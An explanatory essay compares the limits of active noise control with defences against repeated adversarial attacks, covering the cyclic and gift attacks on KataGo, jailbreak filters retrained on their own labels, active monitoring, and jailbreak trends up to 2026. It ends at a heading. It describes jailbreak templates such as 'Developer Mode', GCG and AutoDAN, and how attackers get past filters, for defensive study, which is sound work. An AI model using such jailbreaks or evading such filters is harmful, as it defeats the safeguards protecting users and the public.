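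$$C = \frac{|S_{dx}|^2}{S_{dd}\,S_{xx}}$$

where *d* is the noise at the error microphone and *x* is the reference signal. $S_{dd}$ and $S_{xx}$ are their power densities, and $S_{dx}$ measures how consistently the two vary together. *C* is 1 if a linear filter can compute *d* exactly from *x*, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

We can split *d* into a part that such a filter can compute from *x* and a remainder unrelated to *x*. The filter can cancel the first part, but anything it adds to cancel the remainder only makes more noise. Zhang, Murata and colleagues (2020), in *Coherence-based performance analysis on noise reduction in multichannel active noise control systems*, show that for one loudspeaker and one microphone of each kind the smallest residual that a fixed linear filter can leave is

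$$\frac{\text{residual power}}{\text{noise power}} = 1 - C$$

With a squared coherence of 0.9, at least 10% of the power remains, so the reduction is at most 10 decibels. With 0.99, at least 1% remains, and the limit is 20 decibels. A second noise source that the reference microphone does not pick up can alone lower *C* to 0.9 if it supplies a tenth of the noise power at the error microphone. No linear filter with fixed settings can get below this limit, and one that also has too little time to respond may do worse. Friot notes that a linear filter that never stops adapting is in effect nonlinear and can sometimes do much better than any fixed one. Other nonlinear controllers could also do better if *d* depended nonlinearly on *x*.

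Measuring noise earlier does not always make the measurement more useful. In *Multichannel feedforward active noise control system with optical laser microphone*, Mizutani, Iwai and colleagues (2025) used a laser to measure the noise source's vibration directly, before the sound travelled through the air. They compared this with an ordinary reference microphone and with a system that used both, using white noise between 60 and 2,000 Hz.

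| Reference | Reduction in a soundproof room | Reduction in an office |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary microphone | 6.3 dB | 3.3 dB |
| Laser | 10.9 dB | 5.0 dB |
| Both | 15.3 dB | 6.4 dB |

The laser detects the noise earlier, but it does not pick up the room's echoes. Mizutani and colleagues think this is why the ordinary microphone still helped. In principle, a filter could compute the echoes from the source's vibration if it were long enough to cover them. The filters in this test covered 37.5 milliseconds, while echoes in the office took 400 milliseconds to die away.

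The number of loudspeakers also limits how much noise can be cancelled across a whole area. Zhang, Abhayapala and colleagues (2025), in *Performance analysis of active noise control over a spatial region*, simulated a quiet zone 80 cm across. With seven loudspeakers, most of the noise left below 300 Hz was due to imperfect coherence. Between 300 and 500 Hz, some noise also remained because seven loudspeakers could not reproduce its spatial pattern. Using eleven loudspeakers eliminated this part of the remaining noise.

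### When perfect cancellation needs infinite warning

Meeting the causality condition is enough for perfect cancellation in a duct without echoes. Friot showed that elsewhere, perfect cancellation can require the reference signal to arrive infinitely early, and found two mechanisms that cause this.

The first is an echo louder than the direct sound from the loudspeaker. Suppose the noise is a single click. If the direct sound is louder than the echo, the loudspeaker can cancel the click with an inverse click, then play a weaker click to cancel the inverse click's echo, and so on. Each correction comes later and is weaker than the last, so the series soon dies away. If the echo is louder, each correction has to be louder than the last, and the series grows without limit.

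The solution is to cancel the noise with the echo of an inverse click. But the click's direct sound reaches the microphone before its echo does, so the echo of an earlier click has to cancel that direct sound. The earlier click also has a direct sound, which needs a still earlier click, and the series goes back in time without end. The earlier clicks get quieter quickly if the echo is much louder than the direct sound. If the echo is twice as loud, the seventh earlier click has less than 1% of the original amplitude. If the echo is only 1.5% louder, it takes about 300 clicks to fall to that level.

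A single reflection is normally weaker than the direct sound, but Friot simulated a corner in which two reflections arrive together. With the loudspeaker and microphone a metre apart, the combined reflections were about 1.5% louder than the direct sound. The direct sound took 3 milliseconds to reach the microphone, but greatly reducing white noise required a reference signal 0.4 seconds ahead, which would put the reference microphone 136 metres away. The problem was much milder when the loudspeaker and microphone were 5 cm closer together or farther apart.

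The second mechanism can occur without echoes. With two loudspeakers and two microphones, each loudspeaker's sound also reaches the other's microphone. In one of Friot's arrangements, the loudspeakers were 2.8 and 8.8 metres from their own microphones, and each was 5 metres from the other's microphone. On average, the sound reaching the other's microphone was slightly weaker than the direct sound but arrived earlier, so the system had to cancel it in advance. In the simulation, an adaptive controller with a reference signal 8.2 milliseconds ahead did not reduce the noise at one of the microphones, although that lead would have been enough if only travel times mattered.

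In both cases, a finite amount of warning can still reduce the noise usefully. Friot recommends placing each microphone close to its loudspeaker, which makes the direct sound dominate, although this placement tends to shrink the quiet area.

### A proposed limit for every algorithm

Could a neural network do better than the older methods? Derrida, Lutati and Nachmani (2025), in *Toward Optimal ANC*, proposed a lower bound on the residual that is meant to hold for any algorithm:

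$$\frac{\text{residual power}}{\text{noise power}} \;\ge\; \max\left\{\,1-\frac{I(y;d)}{H(d)},\;\; \frac{P_{\text{unreachable}}}{P_{\text{total}}}\right\}$$

The algorithm sends the signal *y* to the loudspeaker. *H*(*d*) is the entropy rate of the noise *d*, a measure of its unpredictability, and *I*(*y*; *d*) is the mutual information rate, which measures how much information *y* carries about *d*. The second fraction is the share of noise power at frequencies where the path from the loudspeaker carries no sound. The bound assumes that the statistics of *y* and *d* do not change over time, that the entropy rate is finite and that the sound paths are linear.

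The second term is correct, since a loudspeaker cannot cancel a frequency it cannot deliver. The first term depends on *y*, so it describes the output of one algorithm and does not limit a better one. Its proof also has a gap. For Gaussian noise, standard information theory gives a smallest residual share of $e^{-2I}$, but Derrida and colleagues replace this with 1 − *I*/*H*, which can be larger. For example, if white Gaussian noise has an entropy of 2 units per sample and the output shares 1 unit with it, the residual can be as low as $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%, but the proposed formula gives a minimum of 50%. The formula's result also depends on the unit used for sound pressure, because the entropy of a continuous signal does.

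Derrida and colleagues compared the bound with three neural-network controllers in a simulated room, using recordings of babble (many people talking at once), an engine and a factory. All three controllers stayed above the bound. They came closest to it for babble and were furthest from it for factory noise, which had the least pattern over time. Engine noise was in between, even though it repeats more than babble does, possibly because more of its power is at high frequencies. Because of the gap in the proof, the distance from the bound is a poor guide to how much improvement is still possible.

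### Past failures and present inputs

Adversarial training resembles the system with one microphone, because it uses past failures to prepare a model for later ones. A check that examines each input before the model acts, such as a prompt filter, resembles the upstream microphone. It examines the attack itself, so in principle it could stop a new kind of attack.

Timing is easier for such a check than for a headphone. A headphone cannot delay incoming sound, but a program can hold back a prompt until the check has finished, although this slows the reply. However, the check only covers inputs that pass through it. A check on a user's messages does nothing about a prompt injection in a web page that the agent opens later, just as Shen and colleagues' relay on the office door provides no advance signal of noise that comes in through the window.

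The comparison fails at the step after measurement. A noise controller does not have to recognise a noise, because reversing the sign of the pressure gives the right inverse even for a new sound. No such operation exists for text. The check has to classify each prompt as an attack or not, and if its developers trained it on past attacks, it still relies on predicting from the past. At the bookshop, a filter trained on false claims of authority would check the request for a quiz in time but let it through.

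The shop could instead compare each draft answer with the book's ending before sending it. This check would catch the quiz even if nobody had thought of quizzes, because it tests whether the answer gives away the ending, however the customer asked. But it might miss the ending in a disguised form, such as when a customer asks for the murderer's name spelled backwards.

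## Go programs trained against the cyclic attack

Programs for the board game Go are convenient to test first because a lost game is an unambiguous failure. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, which are called its liberties.

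KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses the suggestions to explore possible continuations before each move. A visit is roughly one position that the search examines, and more visits make the program stronger. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimate that a KataGo network from December 2023 needs only 64 visits per move to play better than any human. KataGo learns mainly by playing against itself, which is called self-play.

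### How a weak player beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the weights. The researchers started it against weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

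Their first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones can spoil a player's claim to an area until the player captures them. The adversary got KataGo to pass before capturing these stones, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. The researchers stopped this attack by adding a fixed rule against passing while a pass could still affect the result. They then trained another adversary against the corrected program, and it found the cyclic attack.

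In a cyclic attack, the adversary first places a small group of stones where KataGo can surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones gradually join into a ring, while the adversary builds a wall around the outside. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary then fills the ring's last liberty, captures the ring and usually wins the game.

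This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when KataGo used 10 million. The adversary is still a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs.

### Why Go should be easy to defend

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it seemed to give the defender every advantage. KataGo plays ordinary games far better than people do, and its opponent can only make legal moves, while a chatbot's user can type anything. Resisting attacks and playing well both mean winning, so they should not conflict, and Go has no obvious equivalent of over-refusal. The cyclic attack is also so regular that a person can teach a novice the defence, which is to capture the group inside the ring.

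No program plays Go perfectly, so a determined enough attacker can always find some way to win. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure how much computing the attacker needs. In relative form, their measure is

$$R_q = \frac{\min\, C_{\text{attacker}}}{C_{\text{defender}}}$$

where *C* is the computing used for training, and the minimum covers all attackers that win at least a share *q* of games without using more computing per move than the defender. For *q* = 50%, the ratio cannot exceed 1, because anyone with the defender's budget could train an equally good player in the same way. A ratio far below 1 means that the defender has a weakness which is cheap to find. Nobody can try every possible attacker, so an experiment can only give an upper limit on the ratio.

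### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more rings that fooled the program. KataGo played both sides from these positions, so its training games included rings being captured, and it could learn to judge them better.

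The May 2023 KataGo network was better at defending its rings, according to the researchers' project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues continued training the adversary against this network, the adversary won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

Wu had expected this kind of result. He wrote as lightvector in the Go forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that most of the improvement was in positions a few moves before the ring's capture. The network had to learn that those positions were lost before that knowledge could "propagate backward" to earlier ones. An opponent who made the capture inevitable many moves in advance could probably still win.

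Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later networks. A further-trained cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024 Wu added positions from this attack to the training. By May the same adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%. The researchers then trained another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

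They report that the adversary's win rate against this defence rose from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence. They don't give the number of visits for either win rate. The 8% matches the adversary with the oblong ring, which won 75% and 56% of games in the high-search results just given.

The researchers estimate that training the original adversary further until it could build the oblong ring took 1,448 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is a day's work by one graphics processor of a standard type. They estimate that KataGo's training since December 2022 had taken 18,412 GPU-days, but nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary games. If the games that began from special positions each took as much computing as an ordinary game, they account for roughly 50 to 100 GPU-days, far less than the attackers used.

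A new attacker, however, does not have to repeat the earlier stages. The researchers started from the May 2023 adversary and needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network. The compute an attack requires therefore depends heavily on whether someone has already published a similar one.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's positions covered only rings that somebody had already noticed. Tseng and colleagues tried to cover more by training a defender and an adversary in turn, starting from the 2022 version of KataGo that had no training against rings. In each of nine rounds, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary further until it could beat the new defender or the time for that round ran out.

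With 256 visits, the defender soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, and it still beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even against an opponent that any competent amateur could beat.

Finding the attacks took much more compute than learning to stop them. For example, the defender trained for 10 GPU-days in the third round, and the next adversary needed 273. Over all nine rounds, the adversaries used 5,114 GPU-days and the defender 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. The defender would win easily if it only had to stop attacks it had already met, but the ninth adversary trained further against the ninth defender and then won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

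The researchers also trained an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds, starting from an early version of the original adversary saved before it had discovered the ring. The new adversary still found a cyclic attack. Its ring contains pairs of stones with a gap between them, which are normally hard to cut, and it leaves many of its own stones one move from capture. Go players call this atari, so the researchers named it the atari adversary. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after using less than 5% as much computing as the defender.

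At 4,096 visits, the atari adversary won only 4% of games. Another newly trained attacker, which begins by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The undefended version had lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds of training made the program considerably harder to beat when it searches deeply, but only for some attacks. The ninth adversary's attack still worked at 65,536 visits, even though it had trained only against defenders using at most 512.

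The atari adversary might also have improved with more training. Its progress had stalled when the researchers stopped training it, but the original adversary had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

The defence slightly weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the 2022 version of KataGo won 66% of its games against the ninth defender, though the defender was still far stronger than any human.

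| Program attacked | Attack | Attacker's computing as a share of the program's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original ring | 10% | | 97% | |
| KataGo May 2023 | Further-trained ring | 13% | | 47% | |
| KataGo December 2023 | Further-trained ring | 13% | | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024 | Oblong ring | 9% | | 75% | 56% |
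| Nine-round defender | Ninth adversary | 26% | | 59% | 42% |
| Nine-round defender | Atari adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | |
| Nine-round defender | Passing adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | |

The shares in the table include the training of any earlier adversary from which the attacker started. The nine-round defender's total also includes the training of its eight earlier opponents, since it could not have trained without them. In these results, the attackers always used 600 visits, slightly more than a defender with 512. The extra search does not explain their success, because the atari and passing adversaries still won more than half of their games against that defender when limited to 64 visits.

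### A different kind of network

The weakness may have come from the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer combines a point with its near neighbours, so information has to pass through many layers before one side of a large ring can affect the other. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. In a transformer, every part of the board can affect every other part within a single layer.

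Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a transformer built for images. It won two out of three games against professional players. The original adversary had not been trained against this program, but won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, compared with the 563 used to train the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer became vulnerable early in its training and showed no sign of becoming less vulnerable as it grew stronger.

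One small position shows that the mistake depends on the ring. On an 11 by 11 board, the researchers built a ring that wins for Black. With 512 search visits, the transformer put White's chance of winning at 80%. When they swapped a single stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2%, which was correct. With 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the ring nearly correctly, so in this case more search compensated for the network's error.

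*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results with a network that alternates the two designs. Starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed network in 24%. Both networks were small and had learned from human games. The researchers did not train the adversary further against the mixed network, so the test used a fixed attack of the kind that Wu's positions had also stopped. The mixed design may help, but the test does not show how it would fare against an attacker that adapts.

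Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause if neither design is to blame. A program that plays itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots. If both sides wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither tries to capture it, so the mistake never leads to a loss. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, though they did not test this.

### Variants of the ring, and the gift attack

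Wang, Tseng and their colleagues trained sixteen adversaries against programs that had some defence or a new design, and fifteen of the adversaries used a ring. The rings differ in size and position, and most of all in the group inside them. For example, that group was very large in the second of the nine rounds and a small diamond by the ninth. A person would see these as one trick with one remedy, so they are variants by the definitions used here.

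The sixteenth adversary found a new class of failure, which the researchers call the gift attack. It relies on the superko rule, which forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position. KataGo places two stones where the adversary can capture them, for no benefit. After the adversary takes them, the rule prevents KataGo from capturing one stone back, so a group of the adversary's that should have died survives.

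A game on the project page *Positional adversarial training* shows how long this can take. By move 24, KataGo, with 512 visits, estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm at the time. At move 344 the same kind of gift brought a dead group back to life, and another at move 366 made it lose the game.

This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits against the December 2023 network, after using 6% as much computing. The attack works poorly above about 1,024 visits, because a deeper search finds the disaster, which is only two or three moves away. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 test games at 512 visits against the May 2024 network.

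This weakness apparently predates the training against rings, since Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions. The ring, too, already worked against KataGo before the researchers blocked the passing trick. Each defence redirected the search for attacks, which then found a weakness that already existed. Similarly, in the bookshop example, some customers switched to the quiz, although the chatbot had not become more willing to write it.

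The fifteen-to-one split between cyclic and gift attacks is weak evidence of how often new classes of attack occur. Fourteen of the sixteen adversaries started from one that already used the cyclic attack, and training tends to refine whatever already works. Of the two that started without it, one found the cyclic attack again and the other found the gift attack.

### What the network has learned to represent

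Wu explained both weaknesses in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research. He named about ten ways rings can differ, including their size, how solidly their stones connect, whether the group inside can survive, and how many liberties each group has. Even if each feature had only two settings, there would be about 1,000 combinations. Ordinary self-play explores a similar variety of fights between groups without rings, but it rarely produces rings, and what the network learns from the other fights does not seem to carry over to them. Any one adversary finds one or two of the gaps and keeps exploiting them.

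The gift attack has a different cause. Wu found that the network's raw output for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. The rule hardly ever matters, and the same arrangement of stones is usually harmless, so the network had apparently learned to ignore the rule there, even though one of its inputs marks the moves that superko forbids.

Whether a failure counts as a repeat therefore depends on who or what is comparing it with earlier ones. A person who understands the idea of a ring can easily recognise each new example. The network seems to have learned about particular rings without learning the general idea, so it can fail to recognise the same attack when the group inside the ring changes. Similarly, a linear predictor can't distinguish the output of a pseudorandom number generator from noise, even though a fixed rule produces it.

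This complicates the expectation that training removes nearby variants and leaves distant ones. The ninth adversary's small diamond looks like a minor change, but that adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Distance has to be measured by how the network represents positions, and nobody yet knows how to do that before an attack succeeds.

Some evidence suggests that the network did learn something more general. When Wu added new ring positions to the training in February 2024, the win rate of the attack that produced them fell faster than the original adversary's had after December 2022. Earlier training on rings may have made the new positions easier to learn, though the network's design had also changed. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the remaining weaknesses, and that the obstacle is the resources needed to find them.

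Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, tested how well people could use the attacks. After studying the games, he beat the December 2023 network without a computer's help. With the ring attack made for that network, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. With the oblong ring, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He won with the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. A human attacker can therefore carry some variants over from one version of the program to another.

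### KataGo since 2024

The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. That month, KataGo's developers released the first of a larger and stronger series, which Tseng and colleagues did not test because they would have had to change their software. KataGo's training page lists two more strong networks, released in March and April 2026, and the second is even larger.

Nobody appears to have published a test of the cyclic attack on any of these newer networks. The findings cover versions from 2022 to 2024, so it is unknown whether a newly trained adversary would beat the current ones. Greater strength in ordinary play offers little reassurance, because KataGo was already far stronger than any human when it first lost to the cyclic attack. The newer networks may have learned from many more ring positions, but usually beating the old adversaries would not show that they can resist a new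 one, because the May 2024 network also beat the old ones.

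## A jailbreak filter trained on one month of 2023

The attackers in the Go experiments kept searching until they beat one particular program. Many people who jailbreak chatbots just copy a prompt that somebody else has posted. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) traced how such prompts changed during 2023 and measured how well a filter kept up with them. The filter checks each prompt before the chatbot answers. Because it is a small, separate program, a developer can retrain it every week, whereas retraining the chatbot that often would be far too expensive.

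### Ten months of jailbreaks

The researchers compiled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, each dated between February and December 2023. They kept only jailbreaks that fit in one message and were universal, meaning that the same template works with many different harmful requests. One popular template told ChatGPT to act as if it were in "Developer Mode" and ended with a slot for the user's question.

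About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted templates and voted them up or down. Nobody knows how often people used each template, so the researchers estimated it from the votes in 188 archived copies of the site. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, choosing template *i* with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{\phi_i}{\phi_1+\phi_2+\dots+\phi_m}$$

where *m* is the number of templates on the site. In half of the draws, on average, $\phi_i$ was the template's upvotes minus its downvotes, which imitates a novice who picks something well known. In the others it was the rate at which the template was gaining votes, which imitates an experienced user who follows trends. Negative values counted as zero. Suppose one template has 300 votes and gains one a day, while another has 100 and gains nine a day. A novice picks the newer one 25% of the time and an experienced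 user 90% of the time, so it makes up about 58% of that day's sample.

Another 900 jailbreaks come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from Discord, Reddit and two prompt-sharing sites. The researchers relabelled the collection by hand. They added a different harmful request to each template that lacked one, so that the filter could not succeed by memorising requests. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a project that gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their chats.

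### How the filter went out of date

Piet and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion weights, on the first month of prompts, which people had labelled. A filter can miss fewer jailbreaks by flagging more prompts, so the comparison has to fix the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts flagged. At a rate of 0.1%, the filter missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

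The filter's miss rate had risen about 27-fold, but it still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks without retraining. Nearly all the jailbreaks of late 2023 were therefore repeats of those from the first month, or variants close enough for the filter to catch.

The filter also gives each prompt a confidence score, and its scores for jailbreaks fell slowly over the year. Piet and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks changed gradually. However, they averaged both the scores and the miss rates over 28 days, which would make a sudden change look like a gradual one lasting four weeks.

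### Retraining on the filter's own labels

Having people label every new prompt each week and retraining the filter on the results would cost too much, so Piet and colleagues let the filter label the prompts itself. They trained the first version on the human labels from the first month. It then labelled all the prompts that arrived in the following week, and the researchers added these to the training set as if every label were correct. They trained a new version on the enlarged set, used it to label the next week's prompts, and continued in this way to the end of the year without correcting any of the filter's labels.

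Over the whole test period, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the filter missed about 4% of jailbreaks without retraining. Retraining it weekly on its own labels reduced this to 0.3%, the same as with human labels. Over ten runs of this comparison, the miss rate without retraining was uncertain by about two percentage points, and the two miss rates with retraining by less than a tenth of a point.

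A filter can learn from labels it was already able to produce. In the earlier bookshop example, a filter trained on messages from people who claim to be the book's editor will probably also flag someone who claims to be the audiobook's editor, though with less confidence. Retraining on that message makes the filter more confident about it and teaches it the new wording. The filter may then recognise a claim to be the audiobook's narrator, which it would have missed before retraining.

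Now suppose the lawyer for the film company writes first. If the filter labels this message harmless, the next round of training teaches it that such messages are harmless. Self-labelling can therefore follow a change only if each step is small enough for the current filter to label correctly. The controller that tracks a drifting tone has an advantage because its microphone picks up whatever it fails to cancel, while the filter receives no signal from the jailbreaks it misses.

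Piet and colleagues found several ways to make self-labelling fail. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Set-up | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
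| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| One month, weekly, using only the half of the data the filter was least sure about | 2.0% | 2.2% | |
| One month, weekly, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| One month, weekly, training only the final layer | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

With human labels, every version tested missed 0.3% or less, so the new prompts contained enough information to keep the filter up to date. The problem was the filter's own labels, and retraining on them did slightly worse than not retraining in five of the seven rows. Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once, so a difference of half a point may be chance, but the gap between human labels and the filter's own is too large and consistent to be chance.

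Monthly retraining worked when the filter began with a full month of human labels. In the last month of data, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, the same as with weekly retraining. Starting with enough human labels seems to matter more than retraining often.

The share of jailbreaks in the data may also matter. Jailbreaks make up 17% of this dataset, but the researchers found only 54 among roughly 19,700 WildChat prompts, or 0.27%. They checked by hand only the prompts that drew a harmful reply from a test model, so the true share may be higher. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 0.5% of the prompts the filter flags in this dataset would be harmless, compared with about 27% in traffic like WildChat's at the same error rates. Nobody has tested whether self-labelled retraining still works with that many wrong labels.

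### Noticing a sudden change

An operator may not notice when a filter starts to fail. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) points out that a filter whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until somebody supplies the true labels, which can take days or weeks.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, propose a statistical test that uses the model's internal response to each prompt to detect an unfamiliar attack method. For every known method, the test calculates how unusual the last ten prompts would be if that method had produced them. It raises an alarm when even the best-matching method fits poorly three times in a row. In the experiments it detected 46% of the unseen methods. A version that uses the whole history of the stream detected 65%, but old prompts can still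 affect its results after the attacker changes methods. Both versions take a stream of attack prompts as input, so they cannot by themselves distinguish a new attack from ordinary traffic.

Piet and colleagues take a different approach, which they call active monitoring. It tests what a suspect prompt can do, whatever its wording, and needs no training on jailbreaks.

The monitor begins with prompts that have drawn a reply OpenAI's moderation program judged harmful. A language model splits each prompt into a template and a harmful request. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, into the template one at a time and sends the resulting prompts to a small model, Mistral 7B. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, the monitor classifies the original prompt as a jailbreak.

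The monitor counts types of harm because some prompts produce harmful replies without being universal jailbreaks. For example, if a prompt contains a long erotic story, the model may continue the story and ignore the new request. All ten replies then contain the same type of harm, which the monitor counts only once.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful reply. The paper's introduction gives 4.1% as the share caught, but the tables show 95.9%. Active monitoring missed 18.5% when jailbreaks that drew a harmless reply were also counted. The weekly retrained filter missed only 0.2% at the same false positive rate, so it is clearly better on familiar jailbreaks.

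The monitor did better on two kinds of attack that were absent from the dataset. GCG and AutoDAN are programs that search automatically for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Piet and colleagues generated 24 such texts with GCG and 32 with AutoDAN, and paired each with 50 harmful requests. Among the prompts that drew harmful replies, the results were:

| Attack | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the retrained filter |
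|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |

The filter's low scores suggest that training on a year of repeats and near variants did little to help it detect attacks that work differently. The monitor missed some of these attacks because its language model could not separate the request from text that was partly gibberish. The sample is smaller than it looks, since the 2,800 prompts contain only 56 different attack texts.

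Active monitoring looks for the harmful result, as the bookshop does when it checks each draft answer against the book's ending. It can start only after the model has replied, and it needs up to ten more replies to test a suspected jailbreak, so it is too slow and expensive to run on every prompt. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new jailbreaks for human analysts, who could add them to the filter's training set.

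### Repeated prompts and passive attackers

The 3,000 jailbreaks from JailbreakChat use only 74 of the 76 available templates. Each of the 74 appears about 40 times on average, with a different request attached. A filter that learns a template the first time it appears can catch all the later copies, so the low miss rates mostly measure success against repeats. That is reasonable for estimating everyday traffic, but it can hide a new class of failure. With about 390 jailbreaks a month in the dataset, a new class that was tried three times in a month and missed every time would raise the miss rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

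The sampling also misses templates when they are newest. A template enters the JailbreakChat sample only on the day it received the most votes, so the study cannot show how well the filter would have worked while only a few people knew the template.

The filter may also have learned partly to recognise where a prompt came from, because nearly all the jailbreaks come from prompt-sharing sites and all the harmless prompts from WildChat. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found this problem in similar filters trained on 18 datasets. They ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 8 to 16.5 percentage points more often in ordinary tests than in tests on datasets left out of the training. If Piet and colleagues' filter relied on clues to a prompt's source, those clues would have kept working all year and hidden some of the drift.

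The study also assumes that attackers do not know about the filter or do not adapt to it. Users of JailbreakChat voted for templates that got past ChatGPT's own refusals, with no filter of this kind in place. If the filter had been blocking their prompts, they would have voted for the ones that got through, and jailbreaks might have changed too abruptly for self-labelling to work. An attacker who understood the method could also spoil the filter's training by sending prompts that it wrongly labels harmless. The 5.5% therefore measures how far jailbreaks drifted from the filter while nobody was trying to evade it.

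### Records after 2023

These jailbreaks date from the year after ChatGPT's launch, and models have changed a lot since. No public dataset seems to extend the same kind of record to 2026. A larger release of WildChat covers April 2023 to July 2025, but *Worth the Wait* (2026) notes that the public version leaves out conversations flagged as toxic, which would remove many successful jailbreaks. The public version also has huge, irregular spikes in its later months, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024.

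Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed an earlier WildChat release in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They found that the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time. The toxicity of the chatbot's replies fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower, which they attribute to model updates. People apparently kept making similar attempts, and fewer of them worked. However, the study counts any conversation with toxic messages from both sides as a successful jailbreak, so it cannot separate old techniques from new ones.

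*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) covers the Reddit forum from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about jailbreaking and content rules often peaked in early 2023 or around the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Interest evidently returned with a new model, though forum posts measure what people discuss, which may differ from what they try.

More recent jailbreaks from online communities rarely worked against commercial models. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *PrompTrend*, collected 198 of them between January and May 2025 and tried them on nine models, in 71 reworded or disguised forms. Overall, 2.0% of attempts succeeded, from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. They tested the collection only once, so their results cannot show how quickly defences against it go out of date.

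Experts who adapt their attacks still succeed, but on some models they need much longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. Protection can also vary with the type of harmful content. In one case Davies describes, jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content.

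## A filter retrained on one example of each jailbreak

Weekly retraining kept a filter up to date with the jailbreaks of 2023, which changed slowly. A sudden change is harder, because a filter that labels its own training data will label an unfamiliar trick harmless. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for handling sudden changes. They assume that no defence will stop every jailbreak, noting that people had publicly broken one of the strongest recent defences within hours of its release. The developer therefore accepts that some new jailbreaks will work, watches for the first success, and tries to stop everyone who copies it, much as a noise canceller removes a sound once it starts to repeat.

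### From one jailbreak to a thousand

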